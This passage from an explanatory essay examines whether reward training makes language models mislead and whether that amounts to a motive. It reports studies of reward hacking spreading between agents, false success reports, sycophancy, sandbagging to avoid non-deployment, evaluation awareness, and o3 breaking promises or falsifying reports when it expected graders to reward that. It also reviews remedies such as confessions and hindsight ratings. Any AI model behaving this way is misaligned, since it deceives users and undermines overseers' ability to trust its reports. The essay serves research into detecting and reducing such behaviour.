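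Agents also imitate one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a study of 20,111 agents, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. The goal of passing gives an agent little reason to copy a rejected cheat, so imitation must be part of the explanation. But when agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had anything to copy. Vaid measured cheating on the tasks, and false reports may not spread between agents in the same way.

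Imitation and reward can also work together. If the base policy already tends to end by announcing success, reward training has many such endings to reinforce, just as it can reinforce existing agreement.

### What agents admit when asked

If a model reports success and then admits under neutral questioning that it took a shortcut, its report contradicted the belief it was acting on, which rules out simple ignorance. The UK government's AI Security Institute tried this kind of questioning with its cybersecurity tests, which require models to find a hidden string of characters within set rules. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, four of the models broke the rules in 9.1% to 14.1% of 475 runs each.

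AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models that cheated did not consistently acknowledge it when asked, and that less than half the time they described what they had done as wrong. They often admitted the action but said it was allowed. AISI thinks some of them may have genuinely misunderstood the rules. It also found cases where a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and then took that action.

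Prasad and colleagues found more awareness, using another AI judge to look for signs of it in runs that both of the first judges had classed as reward hacking. For six of the seven agents, the judge found evidence in 88% to 100% of these runs that the agent recognised the shortcut or questioned the method. But DeepSeek V4 Pro questioned the shortcut's validity in only 1.1% of its runs and presented it as a successful strategy in 77.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7% and submitted the solution anyway.

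These agents remembered what they had done, but it is much less clear whether they thought it was wrong. Their justifications resemble the reasoning of Williams and colleagues' therapy-style model, which presented harmful replies as good for the user. A model's denial that it cheated is also weak evidence of concealment if its idea of cheating differs from the tester's.

### Before and after reward training

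The best test of the incentive explanation is to give the same tasks to a model before and after reward training. Thaman came fairly close to this by comparing two DeepSeek models built on the same pretrained model. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, cheated in 0.6% of cases. R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, cheated in 13.9%, and the gap appeared in all four groups of tasks.

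The comparison does not isolate the effect of reward training, as Thaman acknowledges, because the two models differ in all of their training after pretraining. V3 was trained on supervised examples of good answers and R1-Zero was not, and those examples may have made V3 less likely to cheat. Reward training also does not always leave a high rate of cheating, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not cheat at all on the same benchmark. And Thaman measured gaming, so the result is weak evidence of how training changed the models' reports to users. The booking assistant is still the clearest case of training changing such reports, because Williams and colleagues followed a single model through its training.

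Sediqin and colleagues found significantly fewer false claims from GPT-6.1 Sol than from the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on a second benchmark, which tests work at a computer's command line. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that the details of training matter a lot.

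## Whether changing the reward changes the falsehoods

The most direct way to find out whether a reward caused a falsehood is to train the same model on a different reward. Attempts to make models more honest by changing the reward therefore also test the incentive explanation.

### Changing only the payoff

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models on tasks where a checker could confirm one answer but not the other. In one task, the model had to say whether a short program was correct. If it said the program was buggy, it had to give an input on which the program failed, and the checker tried that input. Tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right, so the researchers rewarded the answer "correct" without checking it. The model therefore always earned that reward when it falsely called a buggy program correct.

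Let b be the payment for "correct", r the payment for a confirmed bug, and p the chance that the model's evidence of a bug holds up. Reporting a bug earns p × r on average, so on buggy programs honesty earns more than bluffing when

pr / b > 1

If "correct" earns 1 point and the evidence holds up 77% of the time, a confirmed bug has to earn more than about 1.30 points for reporting a bug to have the higher expected reward.

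The researchers tried ratios above and below 1 in seven combinations of model and task, with tasks that also included logic puzzles and school mathematics. No model that started with a ratio above 1 ended up bluffing most of the time. Models with ratios well below 1 usually ended up bluffing almost every time.

In the logic puzzles, they also compared the checker with a lottery. The lottery rewarded the honest answer with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate, whether or not the evidence was valid, so both rewards were worth the same at first. At a ratio of 0.95, where honesty initially earned slightly less reward than bluffing, all four models trained with the lottery ended up bluffing. The four trained with the checker bluffed more at first, but by the end they gave the honest answer 68% to 85% of the time. Because the checker rewarded better evidence, their success rate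 rose from 77% to about 86%, and honesty began to earn more reward than bluffing.

Some bluffing arose because half the programs were correct, and as a model learned to say so, it also called more of the buggy ones correct. When training included both kinds of program and the ratio was 1.25, one model identified only 26% of buggy programs after ten steps. When trained on buggy programs alone, it identified 92%, but by step 30 it was calling every correct program buggy.

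Rewarding honesty too heavily caused a similar problem. At a ratio of 3, a reward meant to stop two coding models from overlooking bugs led them to report bugs that did not exist. After this training, they recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs, down from 80% and 74%.

Bottman and Oblomkov also fitted a probe to a model's internal activity before the training. In the ten models that ended up bluffing on the simpler logic puzzles, the probe still ranked true and false cases correctly at least 92% of the time. But its scores had shifted towards the bluff, so its original cutoff misclassified most of the cases the models bluffed about. The models still distinguished the cases internally, but this is weaker evidence than an honest answer to a neutral question would be.

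The models were small, and the researchers deliberately rewarded unsupported claims. Within those limits, the causal evidence is strong, because the researchers changed the reward while keeping the starting model, the questions and the training method the same.

### Paying for a confession

A developer can increase the reward for honesty only if something can check the honest answer. OpenAI has tried training the model to report what the checker missed. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession lowers the main answer's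 score.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why this could work even with a judge that is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. If a pass is worth 1 point, cheating earns 0.5 points on average and honest work earns 0.1, so training favours cheating. Suppose a false denial in the confession also has a 50% chance of fooling its judge. An honest confession then earns more than a denial if the judge can verify it more than half the time. The judge should often manage this, because the model can show exactly how it tricked the test, and checking one admission is easier than searching a whole answer for faults.

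The method depends on keeping the two scores separate. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of honest confessions. A model that cheats and confesses earns 0.5 points for the answer and 0.9 for the confession, while one that cheats and denies it earns 0.5 for each. If confessing cancelled the reward for the answer, the first model would earn 0.9 points in total and the second would earn 1, so training would favour denial.

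OpenAI tested the idea by using a weak judge to score both the answers and the confessions. One prompt asked for a letter from a chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to put the required number after each sentence, whatever its real length. In the published example, a sentence of 20 words ends with "(12)". The judge became worse at spotting wrong lengths as training went on. But the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly 100% of its failures to follow the word limits. In the chef example, it admitted labelling the sentences with the required numbers without meeting the limits.

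The contrast suggests that what a model is rewarded for can matter as much as how capable the judge is. But it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the confession reward. To measure that, researchers would have to train a copy of the model on the same task without the confession reward and ask it for confessions too.

The model failed to confess more often when it had broken an instruction out of confusion than when it had done so deliberately. OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not noticed. A confession can therefore help to distinguish deceit from error, but a model that doesn't confess may also be hiding something or have come to believe the falsehood.

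Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of all answers. That total includes answers that followed the instructions, so if the model broke instructions half the time, it would have left about one violation in eleven unconfessed.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version more often reported breaking a particular instruction and less often reported being unsure. Part of the gain may therefore have come from more careful checking rather than a greater willingness to admit known faults. Results appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. The model had read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. It often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had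 done so to stay below the limit.

Even a perfect confession does not change the main answer. The chef's letter still contains false numbers, and a user who sees only the letter may believe them. OpenAI presents confessions as a way to detect bad behaviour, not to prevent it.

### Rating advice after the outcome

Another approach is to delay the rating until the consequences are known. A customer who is wrongly told that a television has 8K resolution may be pleased with the advice until the set arrives. In *RLHS* (short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in a simulated shop like the one in *Machine Bullshit*.

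In ordinary RLHF, evaluators guess how useful an answer will be, and the answer can make them too optimistic. In RLHS, a language model plays a customer who talks to the assistant and decides what to buy. The model then receives the simulated outcome, such as whether the product has the feature the customer wanted, before rating the assistant. The assistant's claims can influence what the customer buys, but not how well the product meets the customer's needs.

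Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people. One version had been trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given in hindsight. Participants chose products to meet set requirements, rated the assistant, found out whether anything they had bought met the requirements, and then rated the assistant again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
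|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit is −1 for a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $500 when the cheapest suitable television costs $400 scores 0.8. The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to return the product.

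The participants rated the two assistants almost equally before they knew the outcome, although one left them much worse off. A company that compared them on immediate ratings alone, as OpenAI largely did in its A/B test of GPT-4o, would have had no reason to choose the more honest one.

The two versions came from the same model and differed in what the evaluator knew when rating them, so the experiment is good evidence that rewarding immediate approval caused the worse advice. The remedy works only if the outcome reveals the falsehood. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so they could not have discovered that an assistant had talked them out of a good purchase. Many chatbot answers also have consequences that take years to appear or are hard to trace back to the answer.

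### Charging for agreement

Sycophancy can be reduced more directly by subtracting points from answers that agree with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty that stops reward training from making such agreement more common. For a given prompt it is

penalty = (1 / β) × ln(M_agree / M_correct)

Here M_agree is the average of e^(β × reward) over the base policy's agreeing answers, and M_correct is the same average over its correcting answers. If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is needed.

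In the earlier example about muscle turning into fat, raters preferred agreement 55% of the time, so every agreeing answer scored 0.20 points above every correcting one. M_agree is e^(0.20β) times M_correct, so the penalty is 0.20 at any level of pressure. Subtracting the penalty from the score of each agreeing answer removes the advantage, and the model agrees 30% of the time, as it did before training. Without the penalty, it would agree 54% of the time at β = 5.

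When scores vary within each group, the required penalty can differ greatly from the gap between the groups' average scores. In another earlier example, every agreeing answer scored 1, one correcting answer in a hundred scored 5, and the other correcting answers scored 0. The gap between the averages is 0.95 points, but at β = 1 the required penalty is only about 0.09, because the rare high score already gives correction a large boost. At β = 2, no penalty is needed.

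Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that agree no more often than the base policy, the one produced by the penalty stays closest to the result of ordinary RLHF. The penalty changes only the balance between agreeing and correcting, so a clear correction still beats a muddled one by the same margin. But the penalty doesn't remove the 30% agreement the model started with.

Their result is theoretical, and they did not train a model with the penalty. Using it would require a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, which can be hard because an answer may support the belief just by leaving something out. A model trained against an imperfect detector could learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Setting a separate penalty for every prompt would also be impractical, so they suggest a single average penalty, which would be too high for some prompts and too low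 for others.

Earlier experimental evidence supports the general approach. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe to detect sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity and subtracted the probe's score from the reward. They then asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, and either told it that the user liked or disliked the poem or left out the user's opinion. For each request, the model wrote up to 32 responses, and they kept the one with the highest reward.

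Choosing from more responses made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion under the original reward and less under the modified one. The language model was the same in both cases, so the scoring caused the difference. But the experiment tested praise for poems, not false facts, and it selected among responses without training the model. Papadatos and Freedman also left it to later work to measure how much the penalty reduces other kinds of performance.

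### Remedies that left the incentive in place

Williams and colleagues tried to stop the harmful behaviour that their simulated users had rewarded, while still training on those users' feedback. They first mixed in conversations from two public datasets meant to teach helpful and safe behaviour. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, the therapy-style assistant remained nearly as harmful. But its scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity improved, so a developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the remedy had worked.

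They also had GPT-4o-mini review the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a set of written principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cutoff. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

In the booking task, filtering stopped the assistant from falsely reporting success, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect. Users still disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant could earn a good rating by avoiding the subject in any way the filter missed. In the therapy-style and political settings, the filter removed much of the openly harmful material, but the assistants still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

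The change in the booking assistant's behaviour supports the incentive explanation. If the false reports had been plain errors, removing them from the training data should not have made the assistant start discouraging bookings. The change also means that a fall in false statements can be misleading, since the assistant can hide failures in other ways.

### Whether honesty carries over

Experiments that train the same starting model with different rewards show that rewards can create and remove falsehoods, but not how many of a released chatbot's falsehoods come from reward. For example, a penalty for sycophancy might also reduce agreement that the model learned by imitating polite text. A successful remedy is therefore weaker evidence about the original cause than a comparison in which the falsehood appears under one reward but not another.

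Developers can reward honesty only where they can at least partly check it, so the value of these methods depends on whether honesty spreads to other situations. Some evidence suggests that it does. The hindsight training used only conversations about shopping, but it improved the model's average score on tests for made-up information from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate ratings left it at 0.43. Sycophancy changed less, falling from 0.685 to 0.667 with hindsight training and rising to 0.700 with immediate ratings. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) found that fine-tuning a model to admit factual mistakes also made it more willing to reveal hidden goals that researchers had given it, though it pursued those goals as before.

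Experiments on how dishonesty spreads give mixed results. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one of their settings often appeared in others. Africa and Pfau (2026), in *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, found much less spread. They had a model infer the gender of blog authors, then trained some copies of it on its right conclusions and others on its wrong ones. The two kinds of training had nearly identical effects on unrelated tests of honesty. Even when they trained on persuasive wrong answers that a probe suggested the model could have avoided, the effect on other tests was weak. This may be because the model learned only a faulty way of guessing gender, and nothing about misleading people.

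Honesty may also fade if a later reward works against it. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model with a reward for valid evidence only, then switched to a second reward. A copy trained only with the second reward mostly bluffed for much of its training, while the first model stayed at least 67% honest. But the earlier training had also made the first model's evidence more reliable, so honesty still brought more reward than bluffing after the switch. In another run, where honesty lost this advantage immediately after the switch, honesty fell to 29% before recovering to 83%.

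A more demanding test would first train a model to be honest on tasks whose outcomes can be checked, then train it on ratings from people who cannot check its answers and prefer pleasing falsehoods. If the model stayed honest throughout the second stage, its honesty would no longer depend on being rewarded each time.

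## Whether a trained tendency to mislead counts as a motive

Bottman and Oblomkov's models bluffed under one set of rewards and mostly told the truth under another. Results like this identify a cause of the bluffing, but they don't show whether the models were pursuing anything. A person who lies for money usually wants the money, but rewards can cause a language model to mislead without the model pursuing anything. Whether a trained tendency to mislead counts as a motive therefore depends on whether having a motive requires pursuing something.

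### What the word can require

In the weakest sense of "motive", a model has a motive to make a certain kind of statement if it makes such statements now because training rewarded them. The philosopher Ruth Millikan similarly explained a biological trait's function by its history. Hearts are for pumping blood because pumping by earlier hearts helped animals survive and produce offspring with hearts. Hearts also make a thumping sound, but that is not their function because the sound did not help preserve them. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping.

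By this standard, the booking assistant's false report of success is for pleasing users, even when it annoys a particular one. The standard excludes falsehoods that are only by-products of the reward, as the heart's sound is a by-product of pumping blood. Wrong guesses on a test whose scorer knows the answers are an example. To establish a rewarded history, researchers have to show that the falsehood depends on the reward, and that the falsehood itself earned the reward rather than accompanying something else that did.

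In a more demanding sense, a system has a motive only if it pursues a goal flexibly. A system that pursues approval would lie to a user who cannot check its claims, tell the truth to one who can, and try something else if neither works. Testing for this requires changing the circumstances while keeping the model's parameters fixed. If the behaviour changes only after more training, the training may have replaced one habit with another.

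The most demanding sense of "motive" requires a desire that is felt, or one that its owner endorses. Harry Frankfurt wrote about addicts who want a drug but wish they did not, and so have a desire they do not endorse. Behavioural experiments do not reveal whether a model feels anything, and what it writes about itself is poor evidence because training shapes that too. When Williams and colleagues confronted their therapy-style model about tailoring its harmful replies, it tended either to refuse to continue or to "admit" the tailoring and double down. That admission might describe a real desire or just be a likely reply to an accusation.

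### Whose intention it is

Some writers attribute the intent to people rather than to the AI. In Undark's *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting* (2023), the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu accept that bullshitting seems to imply an agency that chatbots lack, but they argue that the intent it requires need not be the AI's. They say algorithms bullshit when their creators design them to impress or persuade without taking care that the output is true. In their view, a chatbot that gives the population of Mars as 2.5 billion is behaving exactly as its makers designed it to.

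Bergstrom and Ogbunu's account best fits a model that fills gaps with plausible text. It fits GPT-4o's flattery less well. OpenAI had not asked for the flattery and withdrew it within days, though the reward signals the company had chosen favoured it. Their wording still covers this case because it requires only a failure to take care about truth, but such a failure is weaker than an intention to mislead.

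The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater are more willing to look for an aim in the system. In Liang and colleagues' summary of their view, soft bullshit is speech indifferent to truth, while hard bullshit also misleads the audience about the speaker's motives. A program can easily produce the soft kind without any aim, but it would need something like an aim to produce the hard kind. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* proposes that this aim is to produce convincing humanlike text, to the extent that ChatGPT intends anything.

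A wish to sound human does not explain the falsehoods that reward training produces. "Your booking failed" sounds as human as "your booking is confirmed", so that wish gives an assistant no reason to prefer the second message. The two messages differ in how users rate them.

In *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) call hallucination, confabulation and bullshitting "mental metaphors" and argue that none of them improves our understanding of chatbots' factual mistakes. Even without these metaphors, we still need to explain why an assistant's mistakes about products become more flattering when its training rewards customer satisfaction.

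Liang and colleagues take the strongest opposing view, treating AI systems as agents capable of bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense. They attribute to a system an "effective intent", the outcomes it prioritises, and an "effective belief", the way it internally represents reality. In their shop experiment, they measure belief separately but infer intent from the rise in unfounded claims after training. Rewarding those claims would produce the same rise even without any intent. A better test would vary what satisfies the customer. If a shopper said they would be happiest hearing about a product's faults before paying, an assistant that prioritised satisfaction should start listing the faults, while one that only had a habit of saying yes would keep doing so.

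### Testing for an intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, developed a general test of this kind. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed under it. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car. He would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it, even though he knew the fire would do so.

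In symbols, let π be what the agent does, π′ an alternative, U the value of the result to the agent, and O the outcome in question. Leaving out some conditions about chance, the agent intends O if

average U under π ≤ average U under π′, with O fixed as π would have made it

Some actions have several reasons, none sufficient alone, so the definition also allows O to be part of a larger set of outcomes. To exclude side effects, it requires that no smaller set satisfy the inequality.

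Suppose, with invented numbers, that a booking assistant values only approval, and that users approve of a false report of success 90% of the time and an honest report of failure 20% of the time. If the assistant would get 90% approval whatever it reported, an honest report would be worth as much to it as a false one, so it intends the approval. If the customer would arrive at the airport without a ticket whatever the assistant reported, honesty would still be worth only 0.2, so it does not intend to strand the customer. If the customer would believe in the booking whatever the assistant reported, and that belief produces the approval, honesty would be worth 0.9, so the assistant intends the false belief as a means to approval. If such an assistant knew the booking had failed, it would come very close to lying by Hendler's definition, even if it had no feelings.

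The example assumes that we know what the assistant values. For real systems, Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural version, in which an observer fixes the outcome and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always adapts in the best way for its goals and changes its behaviour only when doing so serves those goals strictly better.

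They apply the behavioural version to the video-game agent that kept running right after researchers moved the coin. Putting the coin directly in front of it made no difference, so the agent had not been running in order to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course for a coin in its path, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

Ward and colleagues also instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped if the user had already mentioned a banana, but kept hinting if the user had mentioned an apple instead.

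Another of their cases shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what it was translating, or changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. Any prompt that tells a model an outcome is already guaranteed also changes the wording, so a single change in the model's answer is weak evidence about its aims.

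Daniel Dennett's intentional stance gives another way to decide. It means treating a system as a rational agent, working out what it should believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that if this strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system has beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense.

The strategy is informative because its predictions can fail. If a model agrees with users because it wants their approval, it should agree less when users won't see its answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that a user's false claim had about the same effect on the answer whether the user or only a private fact-checker would read it. On the questions tested, the models therefore behaved as if they gave weight to what users say, not as if they wanted to please them.

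Murray Shanahan, whom Ward and colleagues cite, warns against describing AI systems with words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends". He has also suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a role, so that a deceitful aim belongs to the character, as Iago's malice belongs to Iago and not to the actor. This is a good reason not to infer feelings from a chatbot's words. It matters less for predicting behaviour, because an actor who never leaves the part behaves just as the character would. The important practical question is how easily another prompt displaces the role.

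### Whether reward becomes what a model wants

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives the best-known argument for expecting reward training to produce habits rather than a pursuit of reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward.

Turner's main example is an AI whose trainer presses a reward button each time the AI puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that led to the reward, and the AI is processing rubbish and bins when it acts. Training would strengthen a thought about the button only if the AI already had that thought and it helped guide the action. If the work took place in a blue room, reward would also coincide with blue walls, but no one would expect the AI to end up pursuing them.

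Turner rejects the common reply that training should produce systems that want reward because it selects for systems that get a lot of it. The same argument would imply that evolution, which selected for passing on genes, produced creatures that aim to pass on as many genes as possible, and it did not. Selection for reward also selects equally for whatever reliably goes with reward, such as putting away rubbish. By the same reasoning, training on ratings could give the booking assistant a tendency to end on good news without any interest in ratings.

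Critics have questioned how widely the argument applies. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer gwern replied that reward is the target for many reinforcement learning algorithms. For example, a system that plans by predicting the reward of each option is built to aim for predicted reward. Turner later added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust behaviour directly, without that kind of planning. This doesn't exclude chatbots, because the methods listed in the note include PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT.

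Pretraining poses a bigger problem because Turner's AI starts with no concept of a reward button, whereas a language model has been trained on text about exams, graders and reinforcement learning before its reward training begins. Thoughts about what a grader wants may be available from the start, and training can strengthen them whenever they help. Turner wrote in the essay that the effect of starting from a pretrained language model still needed analysis.

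The variety of modern training may add to this. Working out what the grader rewards can help with almost any task, whereas a trick for solving mazes helps only with mazes. Turner acknowledged that training on a broad range of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward for this reason, but pointed out that it would select just as strongly for doing the tasks. The argument therefore shows that reward training need not make a system pursue reward, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does so in language models.

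### Evidence that models track their graders

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. In the version OpenAI published, they report that such reasoning increased during parts of the reinforcement learning of o3 and newer models, in games as well as in tests of capability and alignment. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that a related tendency, awareness of being evaluated, rose from 2% to 20.6% between early and late versions from one training run.

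A model can think about a grader without wanting the grader's approval, just as a student who loves chemistry may still ask what the exam will cover. Schoen and Nitishinskaya similarly describe metagaming as broadly useful reasoning that causes no harm in itself, and say it may be hard to tell whether a model pursues a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical reading of their transcripts, quotes this passage.

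To test whether a model's beliefs about graders affect its behaviour, researchers have to change those beliefs. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt works badly because the model may recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that choice, though its answer alone would have made it look loyal to users.

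Højmark and colleagues therefore planted the beliefs by fine-tuning copies of o3 on invented documents. The documents described what different authorities preferred but never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, so the model had no behaviour to copy. They also made the grader's preferences conflict with someone else's. If a model learns only that graders prefer double quotation marks in code, it may use them because it assumes that users prefer them too. If it also learns that users prefer single ones, it has to choose which preference to follow.

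The researchers used three harmless choices of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each of four versions of o3 and gave them 14 kinds of coding task. On average, the grader's influence grew over the training run relative to that of each other authority. The balance among the other three changed comparatively little, so o3 had not simply become more willing to follow any authority it read about. The growth was clear on some tasks and small or uncertain on others.

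The researchers then applied the method to honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, but it can finish its work only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

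| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In one published example, the late version wrote in its reasoning that it would have to break its word, added "This is explicit deception", and then broke it. Højmark and colleagues chose this example for its clarity, but the rates are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the model's written reasoning being accurate. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

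This is the best evidence so far that a reward-trained model can choose between honesty and deception based on which it expects to score well. It also comes close to meeting Turner's criterion. When the late version believed the grader rewarded honesty, it usually gave up the task, even though it had read that the company's leadership wanted it finished. But a reward optimizer would have to make such choices reliably across many kinds of situations, and this evidence comes from only two tasks.

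Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by rewriting the tests. The grader's average influence on a simple choice of coding style was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the trained version. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The planted documents never mentioned rewriting tests, so at least the first model had probably learned something broader than how to rewrite them.

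Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes tasks by how easy they are to game, and that this distinction grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the representation had been contributing to its score.

The o3 results come from a single training run with no safety training, and mostly from short coding tasks. Fine-tuning on invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may show in one setting and not another. A model that tracks what graders reward when it writes code may instead answer questions about a user's marriage by habit.

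### Habits and choices in the earlier experiments

Agreement with users' false beliefs looks mostly like a habit, since it persisted in Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's tests when the user would never see the reply. Training may still have rewarded the habit, but much of the sycophancy in open models was present before preference training, so the role of reward has to be shown case by case.

The booking assistant seems more likely to be pursuing a goal flexibly. Its false reports, discouragement and stalling have little in common except that they hide the failed booking, and a person protecting their ratings might well use all three.

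The reward favoured each response separately, so a model that had learned three habits and picked among them at random would produce the same mixture of responses. When Williams and colleagues filtered the false reports out of the training data and trained the assistant again, it came to rely on discouraging users. Because this change followed retraining, it shows what the reward favoured, but not that the assistant chose a new method on its own.

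Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing the trained assistant's situation without training it further. They could tell it that the customer sees the booking system's messages, so a false report would fail at once. If it then started discouraging the customer instead, it would be choosing a means to an end. They could also tell it that the customer had already submitted a final top rating. If it still hid the failure, then under Ward and colleagues' test it would not be doing so for the sake of that rating.

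Treating users differently does not show flexible pursuit of a goal either, since a learned link between a cue and a response is enough to explain it. The therapy-style assistant encouraged harmful behaviour only in users who rewarded it for doing so, and it learned to single them out even when a favourite colour was the only sign that they were susceptible. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue sets off. Backdoors usually come from someone tampering with a model, but ordinary optimisation created this one.

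### Signals with a history and no motive

Natural selection gave harmless hoverflies the yellow and black stripes of wasps because the stripes misled birds that had learned to avoid wasps. This history does not show that a hoverfly has a motive to mislead, and the same objection applies to inferring a model's motive from its history of reward.

The objection is right that a model's training history does not show that it flexibly pursues a goal or feels a desire. The history is still useful to know. Someone who knows that some harmless insects evolved to look like wasps will not treat stripes as independent evidence that an insect can sting. Similarly, a user who knows that training rewarded a model for reporting success has a reason to check its reports, whether or not it has goals or desires.

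A plover drags its wing as if it were broken to draw a predator away from its nest. Selection also shaped this display, but the plover adjusts it according to whether the predator is being drawn away. The late version of o3 resembles the plover more than the hoverfly, because its honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

An objection from the opposite side is that evolution and learning also shaped people's desires through something like reward. If a model's tendency to mislead doesn't count as a motive just because training produced it, then human desires shouldn't count as motives either.

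This objection is right that a tendency produced by reward can still be a motive. In Turner's account, someone who eats pizza because of past rewards in the brain still wants the pizza. But there is more to a person's motives than past reward. A man who lies about his salary on a date will stop if he learns that his companion has seen his payslip, and he can usually feel the wish to impress. The comparison with people therefore shows that reward can produce motives in the fuller senses, but it gives no reason to assume that reward has done so in a particular model.

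People also differ in whether they pursue a thing or the feeling it gives them. Turner guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat pizza without enjoying it. If reward can become a partial aim for people, it would be unwise to rule out the same for models that already know what reward is.

### What depends on the answer

The most important distinction for predicting a model's behavior is whether it agrees out of habit or in pursuit of approval. A habit of agreeing should appear wherever a conversation resembles the ones that training rewarded, even where agreement pleases nobody. Developers can look for it with ordinary tests and train against it. A model that pursues approval should behave well wherever it expects a check, so a good test result is less reassuring. Højmark and colleagues worry that correcting such a model may only teach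 it what graders reward in the situations they test, though this concern remains a hypothesis. Varied examples may be enough to correct a habit, but a model that pursues approval also needs checks it cannot anticipate.

Whether the model feels a desire makes almost no difference to these predictions, but it would affect how people ought to treat the model and whether it makes sense to resent it.

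Blame usually depends on intention, and the law's categories of intention fit the developer better than the model. Ward and colleagues' definition captures direct intent, meaning results that someone acts to bring about. Indirect intent also includes side effects that are almost certain. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends the deaths of those on board. A company that rewards users' approval does not normally aim to mislead them. If it knows that the reward will almost certainly produce false reassurance and uses it anyway, this is closer to indirect intent. If it merely fails to check, it is better described as careless. Developers now have less excuse for not foreseeing the problem, because published experiments have shown how such rewards can favour falsehood.

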